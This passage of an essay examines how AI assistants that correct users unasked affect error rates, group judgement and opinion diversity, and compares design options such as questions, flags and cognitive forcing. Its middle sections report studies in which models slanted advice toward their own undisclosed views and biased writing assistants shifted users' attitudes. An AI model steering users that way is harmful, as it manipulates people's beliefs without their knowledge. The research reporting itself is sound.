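Suppose people who don't depend on an assistant catch 40% of their errors and people who do catch 25%, a drop about as large as the one Rani and colleagues measured straight after people used the chatbot. The right-hand side is then 0.15/0.75, or 0.20. An assistant that sees half of someone's decisions has to prevent more than 40% of the errors in them, and one that sees only a fifth has to prevent every error to break even. The share of decisions the assistant sees therefore matters as much as how good it is, and it doesn't see many of the decisions people make in conversation, in shops or in their heads.

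An assistant prevents an error only if it objects and the user acts on the objection. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, about 65% of the replies to people who hadn't asked for a check contained an objection. If users acted on 21% of such objections, the assistant would prevent about 14% of errors in the decisions it saw, which is too few even if it saw every decision. But people who ignore four out of five objections are unlikely to become dependent on the assistant. If users acted on 80%, it would prevent 52% of errors in the decisions it saw, and would need to see about 38% of their decisions to prevent enough errors overall.

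This calculation favours the reply in two ways. It leaves out false alarms, which dependent users would be less able to recognise, and it assumes people are as good at catching the errors the assistant misses as any others, though those are probably harder. It also counts every error equally. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone. After adopting such a tool, a hospital might miss fewer cancers overall but more than before on days when the tool isn't working.

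## Whether people corrected by the same assistant come to think alike

A correction can make most of the people who receive it more accurate and still make their combined judgement less accurate. When a vote, a market or a panel of forecasters combines many judgements, people's mistakes partly cancel out because they often err in different directions. Combining judgements doesn't cancel out an assistant's mistakes, because they push everyone who accepts them in the same direction.

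### How helping individuals can harm a group

Suppose three nurses estimate that their clinic will see 70, 100 and 130 patients next week, and the true number will be 100. Two of them are off by 30, but the average of the three estimates is correct. An assistant whose estimate is 110 then persuades each nurse to move halfway towards its figure.

| | Estimates | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the group's average |
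|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70, 100, 130 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| After one correction | 90, 105, 120 | 175 | 150 | 25 |
| After a second correction | 100, 107.5, 115 | 94 | 38 | 56 |
| Everyone adopts 110 | 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first correction cuts the average individual error by more than two thirds, although the nurse who had guessed 100 does slightly worse. The group's average, which had been perfect, is now 105. The last three columns always fit together in the same way:

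squared error of the average = average squared error − variance

Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group's average. Those distances add up to zero, so the average squared error equals the group's squared error plus the variance of people's answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and uses it to explain how a combined forecast from several AI models improves on the average model. Research on human crowds, such as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), calls it Page's diversity prediction theorem.

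The assistant was off by 10, which is better than two of the three nurses but worse than their average. It could have been much worse and still looked helpful. Suppose a group's average starts exactly right, its estimates have variance *V*, and everyone moves a share *k* of the way towards a figure that is off by *b*. The average individual squared error becomes (1 − *k*)²*V* + *k*²*b*², which is an improvement if

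*b*² < *V*(2 − *k*) / *k*

With *V* at 600 and *k* at one half, *b* can be as large as 42. An assistant that gave an estimate of 142 would still make the nurses slightly more accurate on average, but would move the group's estimate from 100 to 121.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found that even a biased AI assistant can improve people's forecasts. In the experiment, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers designed one assistant to give good advice and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both made people 24% to 28% more accurate than a comparison group with a less advanced model. Excluding one unusual question, the gains were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the biased one. A developer who looked only at users' accuracy could easily approve the biased assistant.

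The identity does not mean that more variety is always better. If the nurses had guessed 40, 100 and 160, the variance and the average individual squared error would both have been four times as large, and the group would have been no more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to people who cite the identity as proof that diversity reduces error. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error is no larger than the average of the individuals' squared errors.

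Social influence can also make crowds more accurate and less polarised, according to research summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). One minute of discussion in small groups was enough to improve the combined answer. So a loss of variety harms a group only when it pulls the group towards an answer worse than its own average.

The letter-writer loses nothing if other people in the same position also come to believe the figure is 9%, because nobody averages strangers' decisions about whether to resign. Thinking alike is more dangerous when people vote, sit on a committee, or set prices by trading, because their judgments are combined. It is also more dangerous when a mistake does more harm because many people make it at once, as when every patient with symptoms reads that a positive result is probably a false alarm.

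### Moving together and becoming more alike

People can converge on a true answer, a style of argument, or a set of values, and only in the first case is there a correct answer that could justify the loss of variety. Two letter-writers who both arrive at 9%, the correct answer, have converged on a truth. If both then justify staying in their jobs with the same three reasons in the same order, they have converged on a style of argument. If both come to rank security above time with their children, they have converged on a value.

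A change in people's average opinion is also different from a loss of variety. Suppose an assistant had raised each nurse's guess by 10, giving 80, 110 and 140. The group would be less accurate, but the nurses would disagree as much as before. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), which looks at the structure of student essays, measures homogenisation (a loss of variety among people who use the same system) as

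1 − (variance with AI / variance without AI)

This measure is 0.75 (1 − 150/600) when everyone moves halfway towards 110, and 0 when every guess rises by 10. Most experiments on AI and opinion report only the change in the average, so their results can't distinguish these two effects.

### Studies that compare users with one another

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) make the most relevant direct comparison in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They asked people to write two short essays, one creative and one argumentative, on questions such as what students should learn at school. One group wrote alone. A second had one assistant, either Claude or ChatGPT, that read the draft as it developed and commented in at most 50 words. A third had both assistants, each with its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence.

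The researchers used an AI model to extract the main points from 247 people's essays and calculated how similar those points were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant. With two assistants it was 0.737, almost the same as with none. On a five-point scale, essay quality was about 0.3 points higher with one assistant and about 0.2 points higher with two than it was for people who wrote alone.

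These assistants commented without being asked, which makes the experiment unusually close to unasked correction. The increase in similarity was very small, however, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Two assistants may not preserve more variety than one, since the difference between those groups was not statistically significant. The people with one assistant did not all have the same one, so the result may understate how alike the users of a single model would become. The experiment measured what people wrote in five minutes, which may differ from what they believed afterwards.

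AI suggestions can also remove differences that matter to writers. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared Indian and American writers. According to Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Indians' essays on subjects such as food became more like the Americans' with AI suggestions, and lost details such as rituals. These changes did not correct any mistakes in reasoning.

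### Studies of changed opinions

Much larger experiments show that AI can move people's opinions, but they measure averages. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers set up to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards moved towards the assistant's side.

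That assistant is from the GPT-3 generation, but the effect has persisted. In March 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports that people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position in two experiments with 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warning people beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards did not reduce the shift.

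Warnings worked better when the AI argued openly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to accept a consensus among economists that they disagreed with. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other party's sources. The two sets of experiments differ in many ways, but one explanation is that people can discount something they recognise as an argument, whereas an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of their own sentence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) similarly describes how people who write with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen. A flag that openly disagrees with the letter-writer is more like ChatGPT's argument, and it comes after the writer has done their own thinking.

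In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes extend to people's moral views. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some moral rules hold whatever the consequences, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. If a crash were certain to hurt someone, a self-driving car programmed to follow utilitarianism would minimise casualties, while one programmed to follow deontology might be barred from deliberately sacrificing its passenger.

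In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all the dilemmas alone again. A harmful act led to a better outcome overall in only half the dilemmas. A person who rejects the harm in both halves is following a rule, while one who accepts it only when the outcome is better is weighing consequences. The researchers used this contrast to measure the two inclinations separately.

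Right after the conversations, users of the deontological chatbot scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher on deontology than users of the utilitarian chatbot, who scored about 1.0 higher on utilitarianism. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.5 and 0.7. This is a large effect for one session, but people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some may have repeated answers they remembered.

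The second experiment added a comparison group without a chatbot and asked 274 Americans about 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation, legal euthanasia and restrictions on gun ownership. The chatbots had discussed only moral dilemmas, not these policies, but Lyu and colleagues linked the increase in deontological thinking to lower support for 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for any of the 11. They suggest that approving a new policy, unlike leaving things as they are, feels like an act that might break a moral rule. They found no such link for the utilitarian chatbot, perhaps because people who care about consequences can disagree about what they will be.

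The link to policy is less certain than the moral shift. The researchers measured moral inclinations and policy views in the same session, and some other difference could explain why the two go together. The experiments also don't show whether people became more alike. Two chatbots with opposite outlooks pushed their users apart, so moral disagreement might grow in a country where people used both. A single popular assistant with a strong outlook would move most people in one direction, even if they still disagreed as much as before.

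### Advice that leans towards the model's own opinion

Lyu and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbots a moral outlook, whereas Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, looked for opinions in ordinary models. They asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from student debt to wedding etiquette. They first forced each model to choose a side. Then, in new conversations, a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through.

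Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4 for how far it favoured one side. Suppose a model's reply scores +3 towards the model's side when the user leans that way, and −1 when the user leans the other way. The average, +1, measures how much the model's own opinion influences its advice. Half the difference, 2, measures how much the user's opinion influences it.

All six models could argue strongly for either side when asked to, with almost no trace of the side they had chosen. Their own choices mattered more in the conversations about what to think. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their own, compared with 16% when it matched. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model never mentioned having a view. For three models, the researchers also found a signal of disagreement in the model's internal activity.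 When they pushed against that signal, two of the three models reversed their advice.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly adopted the user's position, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies, and Grok 4.6 pushed its own view. All six models pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy. Developers publish tests of political bias, but Pradhan and colleagues found no similar test for moral advice.

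They warn that an assistant like this could gradually make its users' opinions more alike. This is an inference, because the study had no users. The opposite seems more likely for the models that adopted the user's position on policy. These models give each user a case for the side they already lean towards, left or right, so disagreement between users survives and may grow, but nobody's views are challenged. A developer who trains a model to challenge users more often therefore needs to check whose opinions the challenges favour.

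"Covert" is also a strong word for these replies. The user can read the arguments and reject them, even if the model doesn't mention its own view. And a choice that researchers forced a model to make may not reflect a settled opinion. Still, a user who sees only criticisms of one side may reasonably assume that the other side has fewer problems. In the letter-writer's case, this matters once the assistant goes beyond the 9% and discusses whether that risk is a good reason to resign.

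### How narrow the advice is

An assistant can limit which considerations people hear about, even without trying to persuade anyone. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum and 51,776 human judgements of them. They had models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the moral values that people and models mentioned in their reasons.

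The models' ten most frequently mentioned values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models relied on common human values but rarely went beyond them. Their verdicts matched people's fairly well when people agreed and much less well when people were divided, which is when someone is most likely to want advice.

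Comparing one model with thousands of people is relevant if those people consult the same model instead of each other, even though no single commenter mentions every value either. The models are now old, and Reddit's readers are not typical of everyone. When Russo and colleagues gave models a selection of values that people mention in similar dilemmas, the variety of values in the models' reasons rose by 13.1%, so the narrowness partly depends on how people prompt them.

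Models may also favour some values over others. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability. All three tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection with others. However, they had to pick an option without explaining it, and in a real conversation they might have described the case for both.

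Using several assistants may not restore the missing variety. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared people's contributions to debates in *The New York Times* with what models from different companies wrote on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments appeared only once, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even when the researchers asked for more varied answers, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. If the nurses had used three assistants that predicted 90, 100 and 110 patients, the assistants' errors would have cancelled out too. But errors cancel out only if different companies' models make different mistakes, and many share biases such as anchoring.

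Sourati and colleagues trace the narrowness to how developers build language models. A model learns to predict likely text, which favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones, and later training for helpfulness can narrow its range further. People then publish text they wrote with AI, and developers train new models on it. Their review finds a loss of variety in language, opinions and ways of reasoning, but they note that no long-term studies follow how people's reasoning changes with heavy AI use.

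The table separates what the main studies measured.

| Study | What became narrower or moved | Measured variety across users? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Ideas in people's essays | Yes |
| *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* | Style and cultural detail in people's essays | Yes |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Average opinion of social media | No, only a shift |
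| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Average opinion on social issues | No, only a shift |
| Lyu and colleagues | Average moral inclination | No, only a shift |
| Pradhan and colleagues | Models' advice | No users |
| Russo and colleagues | Values in models' reasons | No users |
| *Growth First, Care Second?* | Models' choices | No users |
| *Argument Collapse* | Models' arguments | No users |

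There is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions and that its advice covers a narrow range. But both studies with a "yes" were about writing, so there is hardly any evidence that people who use the same assistant end up with more similar beliefs.

### Teachers and textbooks

Schools have always made people reason more alike, and people are mostly glad of it. Millions of children learn the same method of long division. The students in the critical thinking course all learned to ignore sunk costs, and nobody would want some of them to keep making that mistake for the sake of variety. It is hard to see why an assistant teaching the same lessons should be more worrying.

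Sourati and colleagues reply that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, whereas language models affect how people write, form opinions and solve problems in general. That distinction holds for calculators, but less obviously for schools, which also shape how people write and argue. A better reply is that pupils have dozens of teachers over the years, and those teachers differ. A popular assistant's opinions reach millions of people, while one teacher's odd opinions about money or marriage reach only a few hundred before another teacher contradicts them.

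A textbook can also reach millions, but parents, reviewers and rival publishers can read it and complain. As *Playing with the dials of belief* points out, people outside the main AI companies have little insight into how those companies choose an assistant's settings, how often they change them, or what the combined effects are. Overnight, a company could make its assistant slightly more cautious about career changes, and no user could compare the new version with the old one. But a company can also correct a mistake overnight, while a bad textbook may stay in classrooms for years.

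The comparison with schools therefore works well for long division and sunk costs, where the lesson is right and anyone can check it, but much less well for advice on when to leave a job, which a school would seldom try to standardise.

### Formal errors and judgements

The nurses' errors cancelled out, but errors that come from a cognitive bias are usually in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove them. Suppose three people get the same positive test result as the letter-writer and put their chance of disease at 70%, 90% and 95%. Their average is 85%, which is 76 points too high. If each moves halfway towards the correct 9%, their estimates become 39.5%, 49.5% and 52%. The average is then 38 points too high, half the original error, and the variance of the estimates falls by three quarters.

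In this case people become more alike and more accurate, both individually and as a group. The new average lies between the old one and the assistant's figure, so it is certain to improve if the assistant is closer to the truth than the old average was. An assistant will often be closer when the error is something like base-rate neglect, but it may not be when people are making a forecast and their mistakes vary widely.

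Kumar and colleagues' other experiment shows a harmless kind of convergence. In the experiment, 315 people tried mathematics problems, and some then received feedback and hints from an AI tutor. On similar problems a few minutes later, without help, 59% of the tutored people's answers were correct, compared with 42% for people who had had no help. Correct answers to the same problem are identical, so the tutor made people's answers more alike by making more of them correct. The researchers lost about half their recruits to quality checks and could not run the analysis they had planned, but the results still offer a useful contrast with the essays, where writers using one assistant also became more alike even though there was no correct essay.

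Formal errors are not always clearly distinct from judgements. The 9% depends on the chosen base rate, and an assistant that used 1% for everyone would mislead all the people with symptoms in the same direction, whereas a doctor who made that mistake would mislead only their own patients.

Some differences in reasoning look like errors only from one point of view. Sourati and colleagues mention research in which Menominee children in North America often grouped animals by how they live together, such as by shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by species and family. An assistant that corrected either group would replace one useful way of thinking with another.

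The sunk cost effect can be just as hard to judge. Someone who sits through a dull course only because they have already paid for it is probably making a mistake. Someone who says, "I've been her friend for twenty years, so I'm going to visit her," also gives the past as a reason, but they may be expressing loyalty. Models that favour growth over connection could easily treat the second case like the first, and their mistaken corrections would then repeatedly push people away from connection.

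An assistant that corrects only some errors can distort a group's decisions, even if every correction is right. Suppose 1,000 people are deciding whether to leave their jobs. Half plan to leave and half plan to stay, and 200 people in each group chose as they did because of a reasoning error. Without those errors, all 400 would switch, and 500 people would still leave. Now suppose the assistant points out only the errors that favour leaving, because leaving seems riskier, and half of the 200 people who made them change their minds. There are 100 fewer mistakes, but only 400 people now leave. To detect this, a developer would have to count the errors the assistant ignores as well as check the corrections it makes.

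## Comparing designs: asking first, flagging and questioning

An assistant that notices the letter-writer's mistake can state the problem, lead the user to it with questions, or ask whether the user wants to hear about it. The choice affects how much work the user has to do and how much harm results if the assistant is wrong.

### Questions instead of explanations

Later work on questioning builds on an experiment that Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) describe in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*. They asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid, and compared three conditions: no feedback, an AI that gave its verdict and explained it, and an AI that turned the information behind its verdict into a question and left the verdict to the person.

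Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression. The evidence given was that one player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question was whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive.

People recognised flawed statements better when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or no feedback. This is surprising because the AI that gave explanations was always right, so anyone who accepted its verdicts would have made no mistakes. Perhaps the questions made people examine arguments they would otherwise have accepted or rejected on instinct. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people keener to check other sources.

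The improvement was in spotting bad arguments, though, and a question like the one about video games strongly suggests that the argument is bad. Someone who learned only that a question signals a flaw would do better on flawed statements and worse on sound ones. The participants also knew that the task was about logic, and they were judging other people's arguments. It is easier to see that one stabbing proves little in someone else's argument than to see that your own test result proves little.

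For the letter, a question in this style might be: "The test catches 90% of the people who are ill. Does that mean 90% of the people with a positive result are ill?" The question takes seconds to read, but a user who answers "yes" still hasn't seen the error, and the assistant then has to explain it or try another question.

"Was this a routine test, or did you have symptoms?" may be a better question. The assistant needs the answer to know whether the true figure is near 9% or far higher. A user who wonders why the question matters has also begun to think about the base rate. If the user did have symptoms, they can say so, and the assistant avoids telling a sick person that they are probably well.

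### From one question to a conversation

Some people need more than one question. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a tutor that debates with people about fallacies, which are persuasive but flawed patterns of reasoning. LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that connects them. In the letter-writer's argument, the claim is "I'm almost certainly ill", the grounds are the positive result, and the warrant is the unstated belief that a test described as 90% accurate is right about 90% of the people it calls ill.

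LFTutor goes through four steps after each reply:

1. It compares the reply with a list of points already in dispute, and asks for a new argument if the person has only repeated an old one.
2. It works out whether the person wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left the warrant unclear, or has made a complete argument that is flawed.
3. It chooses one response to match, which is to explain the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge the assumption or refute the argument.
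4. Another AI model checks that the response does what LFTutor chose to do, and LFTutor rewrites it if not.

If the letter-writer had already mentioned the positive result, LFTutor would next ask about the warrant: "Why would a test that catches 90% of ill people be right about 90% of positive results?" It would refute the argument only after the user had stated it in full. In tests with simulated students, refuting the argument first made the tutor more likely to let the student steer the conversation and to name fallacies without explaining them.

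Twenty people then debated with both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 against 3.35). Shi and colleagues report no test of whether these people recognised fallacies better afterwards, so it is unclear whether the higher rating reflects learning.

People also rated LFTutor higher for holding its position (3.10 against 1.75), and the researchers count any change of position as a failure. That standard makes sense in a lesson about a text that is certainly flawed, but it would be dangerous with a letter-writer who replies, "But I had symptoms," because the tutor could treat a decisive fact as one more excuse.

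*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) applies questioning to people's own writing, which is closer to the case of the letter. The writer finishes a draft without interruption and then asks for an analysis. The program identifies the claims and the reasons for them, then checks each connection separately. One version highlights faulty reasoning in the text and explains what is wrong. In the other, a chatbot asks about one connection at a time, for example "how does Y actually support X?" It adds a reminder to the draft only after the writer has put the problem into words.

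A writer who never sees the problem therefore gets no reminder. That may be acceptable in an essay, where struggling with the argument is part of the purpose, but the letter-writer could send the letter without learning about the 9%. An assistant could avoid this by explaining the error after one or two unsuccessful questions.

The program correctly judged 87 of 100 test pairs of statements. If it misjudged sound connections at the same rate, a draft with ten sound connections would prompt about one unnecessary question. In a pilot with seven people, one of the four who used the chatbot complained that it "asked a question which was answered in the subsequent sentences". The same person said that arguing with it had encouraged them to develop their point, so even a redundant question had some use.

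Questioning would probably be less useful to someone who has already spent an hour discussing false positives with a doctor. An assistant can reread the conversation to avoid asking about something the user has already explained, but it can't see what the user settled elsewhere. Its questions should therefore be easy to dismiss. If the user says "my doctor has been through this with me," the assistant should stop asking.

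### Whether questions improve the work

People can enjoy a discussion and then leave their draft unchanged. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) studied whether students who discuss their ideas with a chatbot go on to write better essays. Their chatbot, MAIKE, looks for weaknesses in an essay, writes eight critical questions and picks one to start with. In "Think" mode, it asks follow-up questions about the idea. In "Write" mode, it helps the student plan a revision but leaves the writing to the student. When the student resubmits the essay, MAIKE compares it with the previous version and repeats the process.

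In the study, 65 students at Swiss secondary schools wrote about whether using AI changes what it means to learn. Some used MAIKE, and others used a simpler chatbot with the same underlying model and the same two modes. The analysis excluded three students who hardly engaged with the task. Essay scores improved for 12 of the 30 remaining MAIKE students and 13 of the 32 others, about 40% of each group. The MAIKE students devoted more of their messages to ideas (56% against 44%), but this did not lead to better essays overall.

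Within the MAIKE group, students who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with −0.14 in the other group. This was one of 13 measures that Favero and colleagues examined, and stronger students may have been better at both revising and improving, so the result doesn't show that moving between discussion and editing improves writing. But it suggests a sensible addition to any question about the test: "Does that change what you want the letter to say?"

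Neither chatbot was supposed to supply answers or text, so the study can't show whether withholding answers helps, as hints seem to have done in the Turkish mathematics classes. It does give an idea of how long questioning can take. MAIKE took a median of 18 seconds to reply, and its discussion of a single question can run to five exchanges in each mode. A user who went through both modes would wait about three minutes, not counting time to think or type. A faster model would shorten the wait, but ten exchanges would still be a lot for a user who just wanted a letter written.

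### Flags and provocations

A flag needs no reply, so it takes users much less effort. It may also achieve less, because people can ignore it. Favero and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 students in which about half made no changes after receiving AI feedback.

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Sarkar (2024) wants AI to do more than add the occasional note. Sarkar describes a history professor who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. It gave the "general consensus" that Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. A historian would ask whose consensus this is and what sources support it, but other readers might not. Sarkar thinks AI should act as a "provocateur" that raises such questions, criticises weak arguments and presents alternatives.

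Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* that this is urgent. They expect developers to keep reducing factual errors in AI output. But people tend to settle for the first answer that seems good enough, so the more work they can safely hand to AI, the less they will think about it.

That is a good argument for criticising AI's own answers, but a weaker one for criticising the user's plans. A provocateur would ask, among other things, whether the task is worth doing. It would ask the letter-writer whether to resign, which depends on values as well as probability. Sarkar's provocateur also doesn't draft emails, so it wouldn't produce the letter the user needs. Sarkar accepts that constant criticism would frustrate users and sees this as a problem for designers to solve.

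In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested a modest version of the idea. They gave 24 people an AI tool for choosing either charities to receive grants or films for a family evening. The tool suggested criteria, such as how much money a charity had requested. Beside each suggestion, half the participants also saw a "provocation", up to two sentences pointing out a weakness or an alternative. One warned that a criterion might exclude charities that help children indirectly.

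Participants thought aloud as they worked and gave interviews afterwards. From their comments, Drosos and colleagues identified five factors that affected how people responded to the provocations. The last column of the table shows how each factor applies to the letter.

| Factor | What participants said or did | What it could mean for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | One said provocations might put off someone doing a quick job | A user who wants to resign tonight may skip the note |
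| Importance | Several said they would think harder about grants than about films | A job is important enough to justify a note |
| Expertise | Newcomers learned from the critiques, while people who knew the field could find them obvious | A nurse may need only a reminder |
| Actionability | One tended to ignore critiques that gave them nothing to do | The note should suggest a step, such as calling the clinic |
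| Responsibility | People wanted to think for themselves, but not about everything | The note should leave the decision to the user without demanding a long analysis |

Some participants compared the provocations to the warnings they routinely ignore, such as cookie notices. Others complained about redundancy, such as a provocation that advised considering a film's age rating when the tool was already doing so. A flag that repeats what users know takes only a few seconds to read, but they learn from it that flags aren't worth reading.

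The comments are more informative than the measurements, most of which showed no clear difference between the groups. People who saw provocations chose less similar shortlists, but the difference could be due to chance. With 12 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a large effect.

People who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestions might be wrong, with a median answer of 3.5 out of 5, against 4 for the others. This was one of the few clear differences, and it was in the wrong direction. People may have assumed that the provocations had caught any errors. The researchers asked many questions, so this too could be a coincidence, but it fits the concern that users take an assistant's silence for approval. It would help if the assistant told the letter-writer what it had not checked.

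The content of a flag also affects what people learn from it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 people. One justified the AI's choice, and the other explained how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The second kind improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own, without reducing their accuracy while they had the AI's help.

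A flag on this model addresses the likely misunderstanding as well as giving the right answer:

"Your letter is above. The 90% is probably the share of ill people that the test catches, though you may be reading it as your chance of being ill. If you had no symptoms, most positive results like yours are false alarms. Before you send the letter, you could ask the clinic whether a second test makes sense."

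This explanation takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. It could help the user interpret the next test as well as this one, though the experiment compared explanations only with each other, not with questions. It also relies on the assistant correctly guessing how the user went wrong. A user who said 90% because their doctor told them so would get an explanation of a mistake they hadn't made.

### Answering before seeing the advice

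Both flags and explanations can persuade people of something false. A cognitive forcing function is meant to prevent this by interrupting quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, made suggestions. There were six conditions:

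| Condition | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | Only the meal and the choices |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and the reasons for it, straight away |
| Uncertainty | The same, with the AI's level of confidence when it was unsure |
| On demand | A button that revealed the suggestion and reasons |
| Update | The suggestion and reasons only after they had made their own choice, which they could then change |
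| Wait | The suggestion and reasons after a 30-second delay |

The last three are cognitive forcing functions. Together they reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the two conditions that showed an explanation immediately, but people still followed some bad suggestions when they would have chosen better alone.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They found these designs harder to use, liked them less and trusted them less. A company that chooses how its assistant corrects people by asking users which version they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets them think least. But an annoying design doesn't necessarily work, since a note that interrupts someone mid-sentence to tell them something false is both unpleasant and useless.

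The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, on average. They may therefore be least useful to the people who most need prompting to check their reasoning, which is a particular problem if the user is frightened or tired.

The letter-writer has already reached an answer, so the assistant now needs to get them to evaluate the correction instead of swapping one number for another. The assistant could write, "I think 90% may be too high. Before I give you my estimate, did you have symptoms, and did the clinic tell you how common the disease is?" The user has to send one more reply, but it gives the assistant the facts it needs, so the pause is useful even if it doesn't make the user think harder.

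### Why asking permission gives something away

Asking first seems the most respectful design. The assistant might write, "May I point something out about the test result?" and drop the subject if the user says no. But the user will conclude from the question that something is wrong.

The assistant in the earlier calculation suspects an error in 180 of 1,000 arguments and is right in 90 of those cases. If it asks permission to point out an error only when it suspects one, a user who is asked can infer that the chance they have made a mistake is 50%, up from 10% before the question. They learn this even if they decline to hear the correction.

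The assistant could hide its suspicions by asking everyone, but it would then interrupt 1,000 people to offer 90 good corrections. Asking in every suspicious case and in half of the others would still mean 590 interruptions. Of the 590 users asked, 95 would have made an error, so being asked would raise a user's estimated chance of having made one only from 10% to about 16%. The assistant therefore has to choose between revealing some of its suspicions and interrupting more people.

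With the letter, the hint could also mislead. "May I point something out about the test result?" sounds like the start of bad news, but the user is probably healthy. A frightened user might refuse for that reason and go on believing the 90%, now with another worry. "It may be more reassuring than you think" would help, but it already contains much of the correction. Asking first doesn't spare people's feelings much either, since workers found an offer of help as threatening as help given without asking.

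The "on demand" button in *To Trust or to Think* appeared for every meal, so its presence didn't reveal whether the person was about to make a mistake. An assistant could put a similar "check my reasoning" button under every reply. The researchers thought people who choose to see advice might engage with it more carefully. But someone who is sure of the 90% has no reason to click, which is the problem unasked correction is supposed to solve.

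Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, tried a compromise on people writing short stories. Their program estimates what a writer is doing, such as generating ideas or revising, from the text and the writer's typing, pauses and deletions. When the writer stops typing for a while, it chooses up to three of 14 kinds of help and prepares suggestions in the background. A small notification then appears, and the writer can open the suggestions or carry on. The writer can also ask for help at any time without describing the problem.

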